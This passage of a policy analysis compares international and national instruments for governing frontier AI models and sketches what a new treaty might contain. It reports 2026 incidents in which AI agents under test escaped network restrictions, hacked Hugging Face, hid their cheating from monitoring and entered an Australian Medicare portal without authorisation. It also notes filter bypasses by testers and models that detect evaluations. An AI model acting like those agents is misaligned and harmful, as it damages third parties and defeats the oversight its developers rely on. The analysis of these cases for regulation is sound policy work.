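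A channel between governments also depends on the reports that reach it. In October 2026 American agencies published ten practices, which Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin describe as voluntary, for handling incidents during training or testing in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take. The White House separately called on companies to disclose such incidents immediately. If a company did not disclose one, the American government might have nothing to pass on to Beijing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found the same weakness more widely, with clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks and rehearse their responses.

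### The instruments side by side

| | Whom it binds | General-purpose models | Before release | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly's civilian AI resolutions | Nobody | Large language models, in passing | States should encourage testing | Nobody | Nothing |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody | Not mentioned | States should introduce impact assessments | UNESCO collects states' reports | Nothing |
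| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, once it is in force | Not mentioned | Risk assessments; most research is exempt | Conference of the Parties | Recommendations |
| EU AI Act | Providers on the EU market | Own chapter; upper tier presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, security | EU AI Office | Fines, restriction, withdrawal |
| Hiroshima code | Nobody | "Most advanced" systems | Internal and outside testing | Nobody; the OECD publishes answers | Embarrassment |
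| Seoul commitments | Nobody; companies pledge | Frontier models | No release above the company's own thresholds | The company | Embarrassment |
| Safety institutes' network | Nobody | Main subject | Tests if the company agrees | The institutes | Nothing |
| US–China channel | The two governments, politically | No published definition | Nothing | No published procedure | Nothing announced |

### One model on its way to release

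Suppose an American laboratory is training the model from the earlier calculation, with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and wants to release it worldwide in May 2027. The laboratory has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code.

The AI Act would apply first. It requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, so the AI Office could learn of this model before its training ends. The same model would not count as a frontier model in its home state of California, where a 2025 law, which Schwab and colleagues use for comparison, covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

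In March the laboratory tests the finished model and finds that it helps beginners write working malware. The Council of Europe convention would not apply even if in force by then, because this is ordinary research in a country that has not ratified it. The UNESCO Recommendation deals with systems in use and contains nothing specific to this case. Under the General Assembly's resolution, the American government should encourage testing, but the laboratory has already tested the model.

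The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments are more useful. The laboratory should reduce the risk before release and bring in outside testers under the Hiroshima code, and the Seoul commitments require it to compare the result with its own threshold. Perhaps its framework rules out models that give "substantial" help to beginners. Its managers then have to decide whether this help is substantial while a competitor is about to release a similar model. They add a filter that refuses requests for malware, test again, and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The British institute gets the model for a week, bypasses the filter twice, and tells the laboratory, which repairs both faults.

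By the release date, the laboratory must have completed the evaluations that Article 55 requires. As a signatory of the Code, it also sends the AI Office its report on the model. It then releases the model without approval from any official, since none is required. If the AI Office reads the report in June and considers the filter too weak, it can evaluate the model itself and order changes or a withdrawal in the EU. Customers in Brazil or Indonesia would keep the original version unless the laboratory changed it for everyone.

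A laboratory that signed nothing and stayed out of Europe could avoid nearly all of these instruments' requirements. If it also published its model's weights, neither the filter nor an order from the AI Office in June would have much effect.

### What twenty other jurisdictions have done

National laws could fill some of these gaps, and the most detailed attempt to find out whether they do is a study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues. It covers the EU and nineteen countries, including Japan, Britain, India, Kenya, Peru and Switzerland. By their measure, none of the twenty hosts a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's official sources for provisions that respond to general-purpose AI, under four headings: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of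 serious incidents. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing the search, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

They found 101 relevant instruments with 382 provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions under at least three of the four headings, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The gap between coverage and binding law is widest for testing. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and 90 allow or require the company or agency to assess itself. Most name a kind of test without specifying what result would count as a failure.

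Most of the prohibitions (90) forbid a use of AI, while 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. Testers can check for a forbidden capability before a model is released, but a forbidden use cannot happen until somebody has the model. None of the prohibitions has a defined capability threshold at which it takes effect.

No jurisdiction outside the EU currently requires providers to report serious AI incidents. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Several of the existing duties use older reporting systems for cyberattacks or financial crime, so an AI failure that involves neither might go unreported.

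South Korea is the hardest case to classify. It has a binding AI law with a compute threshold, but the study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The evaluation chapter, however, counts an article of the Korean law as one of two binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model. So at most two of the twenty have such a duty.

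Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU ranks first partly because they took much of their framework from the AI Act. They also studied texts rather than behaviour, which can make a country look weaker than it is. Japan, for example, has no binding law in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The sample was also not random. However, none of these limits would hide a law requiring developers to have outsiders test their models before release, and the researchers found no such law.

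Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would legally require providers to carry out evaluations. Brazil's has been before the legislature since 2023 and Chile's since 2024. None of the four had passed by the end of July 2026, and two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

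## How far these instruments reach the developers of frontier models

A text reaches a frontier developer to the degree that it changes what the developer must do or actually does. An instruction from an international meeting has to pass through five steps before it affects a model:

1. An international body adopts a text that asks for something definite.
2. A state consents to be bound by it.
3. The state turns it into national law.
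4. The law applies to a developer, because the developer works or sells within that state's power.
5. The developer makes a different decision about how to train, test, secure or release a model.

### Where each kind of instrument stops

If the General Assembly passed a resolution calling on developers to test every new model for hacking ability before anyone uses it, no government would have to write a law requiring those tests, because governments don't accept a duty when they let a resolution pass. Resolution 78/265 is also weak because its clause on testing doesn't specify what to test for.

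A treaty would oblige the states that ratify it to pass the law, but it would fail at step 4 for developers in other states. If a hundred states ratified it and the United States did not, a Californian company could train and test models as before, unless those hundred states also closed their markets to untested models.

The EU AI Act starts at step 3 and covers foreign developers through their sales. It is less clear how much such a rule changes what developers do outside the EU market. Schwab and colleagues review two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that developers can train one model, then give European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum, at little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market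 is expensive.

Whether a measure adopted for one region benefits people elsewhere probably depends on the measure. A developer can't protect a model's weights from theft only for Europe, so better security benefits everybody. But it can easily turn on a filter for French users and not for Brazilian ones.

Step 5 is the hardest to observe from outside. According to the UN Panel's July report, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures.

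### Ten per cent of the computing power

The Panel's figures give a rough idea of how much depends on two governments. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If every other state accepted a rule on training and applied it on its own territory, the rule would cover

100% − 75% − 15% = 10%

of that computing power. In the General Assembly, the same coalition would have 191 of the 193 votes, or 99%.

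| States that accept the rule | Share of computing power covered |
|---|---|
| All except the United States and China | 10% |
| All except the United States | 25% |
| All except China | 85% |
| All | 100% |

The underlying count is from March 2025 and is incomplete. If China's share stayed at 15%, an American share of 65% would raise the share of all other countries from 10% to 20%, and an American share of 80% would lower it to 5%. The United States and China accounted for about 88% of notable models in 2025, which leaves a similar share, about 12%, for other countries.

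The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026) describes the United States as "controlling" three-quarters of the computing power, but the Panel's figures show where that power is located. A rule in Norway would apply to an American company's training run there, but the company could avoid it by moving the run to Texas, so even 10% overstates the share of computing power that such rules can reach.

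In other respects it is too low, because it leaves out access to markets and the supply of chips. The EU has a small share of the computing power, but it can impose obligations on OpenAI and Google because it controls access to its market. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a Dutch export licence can affect far more computing power than the Netherlands has. The Dutch government has so far used such licences mainly to restrict sales to China, largely at American urging, and never to make a developer test a model.

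Dependence also gives the supplying countries influence over other countries. The UN Panel writes of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" and expects national security concerns to limit who gets the most powerful models. A government that threatens to block an American model has to consider whether it could manage without one.

### American state laws and Chinese rules

The laws that most directly bind frontier developers outside the EU are domestic ones in the two countries that build most of the models. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and it reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, such a company must:

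- publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, including the company's assessment of catastrophic risks;
- send its catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office.

The duty to comply with the framework makes a company's own promises legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI itself rated a "high" cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). A year earlier, those commitments would have been only voluntary. But the company still writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which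 is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Two other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Unlike California's law, this gives the state a say before release, although much of the assessment concerns forbidden content. The measures exempt companies that develop a model but don't offer it to the public in mainland China. They would therefore not apply to a laboratory's internal tests, where the best-known incidents of 2026 began.

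### The attack on Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, as KQED reported, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

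Resolution 78/265 covers this activity, and its clause on investing in security is the most relevant. Its clause on reporting incidents applies only once a system is in use, and these agents were still being tested. The clause on testing before release would not have helped, because OpenAI was already testing the agents. A future rule that requires tests would have the same gap unless it also covered how to contain the tests.

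Two UN texts on cyberspace come close to applying. The General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms in 2015 under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but nobody has shown that the American government knew of the agents' activity. The UN cybercrime convention covers illegal access to computers, but it isn't in force, and it requires intent, which is hard to attribute to OpenAI's staff if the agents acted on their own.

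None of these texts required OpenAI to notify anyone of the hack. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the hack would count under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

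The doubt comes from California's definition. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt. The category for a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring seems closer, because the agents tried to hide their cheating. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

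According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found related weaknesses in the law. It does not require reports of near misses and has no way to add up connected incidents that each fall below the threshold.

In August OpenAI proposed closing part of the gap by asking California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In 2024 OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed. Engadget misidentifies that bill as SB 53, which was introduced only in 2025.

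California's strongest response relied on much older law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents.

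California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, a state judge will decide how a frontier developer runs its tests, and no international instrument will be involved.

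### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident, in June 2026, crossed a national border. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

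Government emails and messages released in November show that the news spread slowly. The dates below are Australian and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
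| 11 September | Staff of the agency that runs Medicare notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Australians hear of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York | 97 |

Resolution 78/265 applied here as loosely as it did to Hugging Face. Again, no UN text required OpenAI to notify the victim, or required the American government to notify the Australian government. Published accounts don't identify an Australian law that required notification either. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

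A duty to notify would have shortened only part of the delay. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have required OpenAI to send the email by 27 August, two weeks before it did. In the 54 days before 12 August, OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days before the news reached the Prime Minister's office.

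Under California's law, reports go to a California office, so even if the incident had met the reporting threshold, OpenAI could have complied fully without notifying the Australian government.

Australian authorities acted quickly once they knew. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had broken the law and whether the law was adequate, and the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that a parliamentary committee questioned the company, and that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described new internal measures against rogue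 agents. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

A country that hosts no frontier developer obtained an apology and promises of better conduct from OpenAI within two weeks of going public. It had no power to inspect OpenAI's training runs, but it could point to a victim, it had a parliament, and OpenAI wanted to keep its customers there. A poorer country with a smaller market might have obtained much less.

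### What the UN bodies did

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. This was 67 days after the first disclosure, which is fast for a UN body. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It reviews safeguards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but makes no recommendations. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

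The most useful finding on notification is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. For example, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach weeks before the Panel finished its brief, but Albanese did not make it public until two days after the brief came out.

Secretary-General Guterres supported the brief and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to work with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He also welcomed a declaration by 22 countries that AI must remain under human control. Two days later the Security Council held its briefing on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI at the General Assembly's yearly debate, up from five speakers four years earlier.

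The UN bodies gave the incidents a great deal of attention, but they did not investigate OpenAI, ask the United States to account for the company's conduct or set up a way for one government to warn another. The Assembly could have recommended such a warning system, though it could not have imposed one.

### Indirect influence

International texts can also influence companies without becoming law, for example through the wording of national laws, technical standards, government purchasing, publicity or companies' own endorsements. However, no documented case is known of a frontier developer changing a model, a test or a release because of a UN text. Such influence would be hard to see, since a manager who took a resolution seriously might never mention it in public. But the cases in which developers did make such changes have other explanations.

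Lawmakers seeking wording on frontier models have had better sources than the UN instruments. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the EU AI Act. California's law uses its own terms, such as "catastrophic risk", and the safety frameworks published under it resemble what companies promised at the Seoul summit, which was held outside the UN. The General Assembly's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" itself came from American policy.

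UN instruments could more plausibly reach developers through standards. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked standards organisations to work together on AI safety. If those organisations produced a standard for containing agents during tests, a large developer in California would have to describe in its framework how it approaches international standards. If it wrote that it follows the standard, SB 53 would oblige it to do so. A sentence in a UN text could thus become enforceable without a treaty. But the developer could also satisfy the duty to describe its approach by writing that it has considered the standard and prefers its own methods.

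Governments can also set terms when they buy AI. The Assembly lists procurement among the stages of an AI system's life cycle, and a contract can bind a foreign company that no local law covers. Australia, for instance, could require OpenAI, as a condition of purchase, to report any intrusion into a government system within three days. This works when the developer values the buyer's business, but it doesn't help victims who aren't customers. There is no public sign that a UN text has led to such a clause.

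Publicity clearly affected OpenAI in the Medicare case. Albanese made his announcement in New York because he was there for the General Assembly, so the UN gave him an occasion and a larger audience. But OpenAI apologized to the Australian parliament, which was not acting on the UN's behalf.

Company endorsements are the weakest evidence because they require little of the company. Altman and Amodei both addressed the Security Council, but speaking at a meeting doesn't commit a company to anything. OpenAI's support for a stricter California law is more specific, since lawmakers can put the proposal into a bill, but it dates from August, weeks before the Panel's brief and the Council's meeting. On 4 September the sponsors of the three American state laws asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a pact on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. According to KTVU, they turned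 to the companies because they thought AI would probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action".

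## What an instrument for general-purpose AI would contain

The incidents of 2026 point to duties that no UN text places on anyone, such as containing a model during tests, warning the victims when a test goes wrong, or showing an official the results before release. Researchers had been proposing agreements with such duties for several years. The proposal that came closest to the General Assembly is a May 2025 report on artificial general intelligence.

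### The report of the Council of Presidents' panel

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly convened nine experts to write the report. The Council, made up of former presidents of the Assembly, is not a UN organ and has no powers under the Charter. David Wood, writing as dw2 (2025) in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares it to Britain's House of Lords, which, unlike the Council, can delay a law. In April 2025 the Council was still hoping for observer status at the Assembly, according to its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025).

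The Council's work can be mistaken for the UN's. The declaration has a UN document number only because Slovakia, which hosted the Council's meeting, asked the UN to circulate it. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributed the experts' warning to "The United Nations", although no UN organ had commissioned or adopted their text. The Council's chairman, Han Seung-soo, appointed the expert panel. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired it. The members included Yoshua Bengio, now a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Lan Xue of China.

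In *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), all nine say that AGI might well arrive within the decade. They fear that humans could lose control of it for good, that it could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and that a few companies or states could use it to entrench their power. They ask the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and to consider four steps there:

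- a global observatory that tracks AGI research and gives governments early warnings;
- an international system of best practices and certification for "secure and trustworthy AGI";
- a UN framework convention with shared objectives, "flexible protocols", tiers of risk, and red lines for development;
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible, perhaps on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

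The report is only a few pages long and only outlines the steps. The paragraph under the heading on certification repeats a general sentence from earlier, probably through an editing slip, so it never explains who would certify what. A year later, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council, added a little detail. Certification would cover security, development and use, and someone would verify that a system is under control, does not deceive and is aligned with human values, though nobody yet has a reliable test for alignment.

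### What had come of it by late 2026

The panel's report went to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), but the Assembly has not held the special session. Under Article 20 of the Charter, the Security Council or a majority of member states (at least 97) would have to request one. Fucsko's *A Necessary Precaution* (March 2026) still argued for a special session, in support of an open letter issued through the Club of Rome.

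Glenn's slides from May 2026 list the session among ideas "for discussion", along with a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI and a draft resolution under which a "Committee of the Willing" would carry out the agency study. José Jaime Villalobos, another member of the panel, was leading work on the draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. None of these ideas had become an official UN negotiation.

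The Scientific Panel does part of the observatory's job but has no right to see unreleased models. Glenn quotes Bengio as regretting that the Panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said most members worried more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and some resisted discussing "more hypothetical" dangers. He expected the Panel to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might result. He was too pessimistic, since the Panel's July report warned about loss of control and its September brief was devoted to it.

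Guterres made the most recent official proposal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The framework would cover common safety measures and testing. But the summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework should help each country build its own mechanisms. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

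### Rival designs

A framework convention sets out aims and institutions and leaves the more demanding obligations to later protocols, which states join separately. The model is the pair of treaties on the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to little more than research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set dates and quantities for cutting the chemicals that deplete ozone.

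*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare, Dimowo and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same structure for AI, with a safety protocol that could have four tiers. Low-risk AI would need no international rules. Higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI. States would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. The Council's panel cites this proposal, and its own convention has similar tiers. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) also examines the prospects of a framework convention and considers issues on which states already converge.

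Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that each government license its own developers under national law, and that an International AI Agency check whether each national system meets a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", states without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them an incentive to seek certification. Belfield compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states that give up nuclear weapons keep access to civilian nuclear technology.

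Belfield's agency, like the IAEA, would spread the benefits of the technology and monitor safeguards. He would build it up gradually, starting with joint evaluations of models by the existing safety institutes, followed by agreed safeguards and then trial inspections of data centres. He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs themselves. Fewer organisations would then do the riskiest work, but China would not be part of the project at first.

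Other proposals would limit training directly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a possible agreement between the NATO countries and China that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The cap would slow AI progress rather than stop it, because better data and algorithms would still improve models trained below the limit.

Finke mainly asks when the parties should raise the cap. The arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed offer little guidance, since none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. An ideal condition would track the real danger, make clear when it has been met, respect the parties' sovereignty and have a precedent, but these aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to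 advance rapidly once the cap ended. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions. He also recommends allowing parties to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice.

Red lines are the simplest design, because states would agree only on what nobody may build or do. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Dario Amodei has proposed, is a red line on use. A ban on training a model that can copy itself to other computers without permission would be a red line on capability. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, now Bengio's co-chair, announced their appeal at the General Assembly. A few weeks before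 that deadline, governments are not publicly negotiating such an agreement.

These designs can be combined, but they reflect different degrees of trust in testing. Licensing works only if evaluators can tell an acceptable model from a dangerous one. A cap on training makes more sense to people who doubt that evaluators can do this. The UN Panel's finding that leading systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested gives that doubt some support.

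### Support from scientists and companies

Scientists have asked for international rules more than once. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to prepare for emergencies, create a framework for assuring safety, and fund research on independent verification.

Some companies have made similar suggestions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in early 2026 that the world may need "something like the IAEA", according to Glenn's slides. Microsoft wants countries to work together to "monitor for and respond to globally significant safety and security risks". In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta did not, Mediafax reports. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed France's Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's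 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. President Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can enter markets.

A company risks little by supporting rules that nobody has written. Microsoft's aim could be met without anyone delaying a model, and an agency "like the IAEA" could be anything from an inspectorate to a conference secretariat. A better test of a developer's support would be whether it accepted a draft under which an official could refuse its next training run. Aguirre (2026) made a related complaint for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcoming governments' calls for pacing and coordination but asking for practical solutions.

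### Which models the duties would cover

Any instrument needs to define which models its duties apply to. The main possible criteria are the computing power used in training, what the model can do, and how independently it acts.

Belfield favours compute because a government can know how much a model will use before training starts, whereas it often learns of a capability only after training or even release. Frontier training also needs large and visible data centres, so the regulator would need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He acknowledges that the approach would lose much of its appeal if more computing power stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers could spread training over many small sites.

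A fixed number would also go out of date in both directions. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would then take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>

in 2028, and would fall well below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> without being any less dangerous. Meanwhile the frontier would move up. Belfield cites an estimate that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations could be possible by 2030, which is 2,000 times the same threshold. By then the old number might catch many ordinary models and still miss some dangerous ones. The parties would need a quick way to change it, such as a technical annex that a committee can revise without a new round of ratifications.

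A capability trigger is closer to the harms people fear. The duties might apply, for instance, to any model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. But someone has to define "substantial", and the tests come after training, when the model's weights may already have been stolen. A model may also score below its real ability if it detects that it is being tested.

The autonomy trigger appears in the mandate of the Council's panel, which describes AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems. Glenn's slides give a stricter version, which they attribute to the head of Microsoft AI. People should shut a system down when it can do all of the following without human involvement:

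1. improve itself repeatedly by rewriting its own code;
2. set its own goals;
3. acquire resources;
4. act autonomously.

Because all four must apply, the rule would take effect late. OpenAI's agents acted autonomously when they attacked Hugging Face, but published accounts do not describe them rewriting their own code, so the rule would probably not have applied. A company could also keep a system outside the definition by having an employee approve each change without reading it. Autonomy also depends on the tools and permissions people give a model, so the treaty could cover the same weights in one product but not in another.

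"AGI" would be the worst trigger because its meaning is still disputed. The panel's report and its mandate define it differently, and Glenn notes that some people think AGI already exists by one definition.

The best solution is probably to use several triggers at different times. The instrument could require developers to notify their governments before training a system above a compute threshold. Test results could then determine the conditions for release, and the system's autonomy could determine how strictly the developer must contain it.

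### The parts beside existing UN texts

| Part | What UN texts already provide | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No threshold; the same clauses cover all civilian AI | A line between frontier models and the rest |
| Duties of states | Encouragement to develop rules and frameworks | A duty to license and supervise developers |
| Testing before training | Encouragement to identify risks during design | A written safety case, and a power to refuse the run |
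| Testing before release | Encouragement of measures for testing | Independent tests, pass marks, and a power to delay release |
| Incident notification | Encouragement to let users and outsiders report faults in systems already in use | Deadlines, warnings between governments, and cover for internal tests and near misses |
| Institutions | The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | Access to unreleased models; a body that can find a state in breach |
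| Help for states without capacity | Many requests, mostly for training and access, with no assured money | Funding within the agreement, and evaluators as well as users |

The central duty could follow the Outer Space Treaty's rule that a state must supervise its private operators and is responsible for what they do. Applied to AI, this rule would make the United States answerable to Australia for the Medicare breach. The principle has led to at least one payment in space law. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. A government that might have to pay for its companies' accidents would have a reason to supervise them even if it were never inspected.

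For testing before training, Belfield suggests that a developer first notify its government of a planned frontier run and later, as risks grow, submit a safety case. This is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those written for nuclear power plants. It would cover the capabilities the developer expects, its security against theft and its plans for evaluation. Eventually, each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches already do. When Belfield wrote, companies made such runs once or twice a year, so ten companies would submit at most about 20 cases annually. The number would be larger now if each major round of further training counted as a new run, so the instrument would have to specify whether it does.

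A safety case should also describe how the developer will contain the model during testing, because agents in OpenAI's tests escaped containment in the summer of 2026. Belfield, writing in 2024, is mainly concerned with preventing theft.

Before a model's release, independent testers would examine it, and the regulator could authorise it, require more tests, or order better safeguards or further training. This check should come before the laboratory first uses the model internally with access to outside systems, not only before sale, because a laboratory may use a model for months before customers see it. The check matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

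Nuclear law again offers a model for notification. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. By September states had adopted a convention that requires governments to notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a nuclear accident may affect. It entered into force a month later. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for more openness about serious AI incidents and near misses, but as a shared practice rather than a duty. A binding version would require the developer to notify its own government, which would then notify the government of the affected country. It would also need a rule on monitoring, as the Medicare breach showed.

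The largest cost differences between the designs come from their institutions. An observatory could grow out of the Scientific Panel if governments gave it money and access. Belfield's agency would need inspectors, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues add a political council. Proposals also differ on where such bodies belong. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a UN-centred system and also mentions China's proposal for a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

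Existing texts cover help for poorer states more fully than any other part of such an instrument, though the help so far is modest. Guterres counts 27 centres of excellence in a UN-supported network, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to digital incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Gill's figures. A government without such a team could receive a warning under the new instrument and have nobody to act on it. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would give poorer states a tangible benefit for joining.

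### The case in premises

The argument for a dedicated instrument can be set out as follows:

1. Some serious risks from frontier models cross borders, and states cannot control them by acting separately.
2. Present instruments and laws leave an important part of those risks uncovered.
3. Enough states, including the United States and China, could agree on an instrument that covers it.
4. The parties could check one another's compliance and would have reason to keep the agreement.
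5. So states should negotiate such an instrument.

The first two premises concern need, but the conclusion also depends on consent and compliance. An agreement that the main powers reject or ignore would not meet the need.

### Do the risks cross borders?

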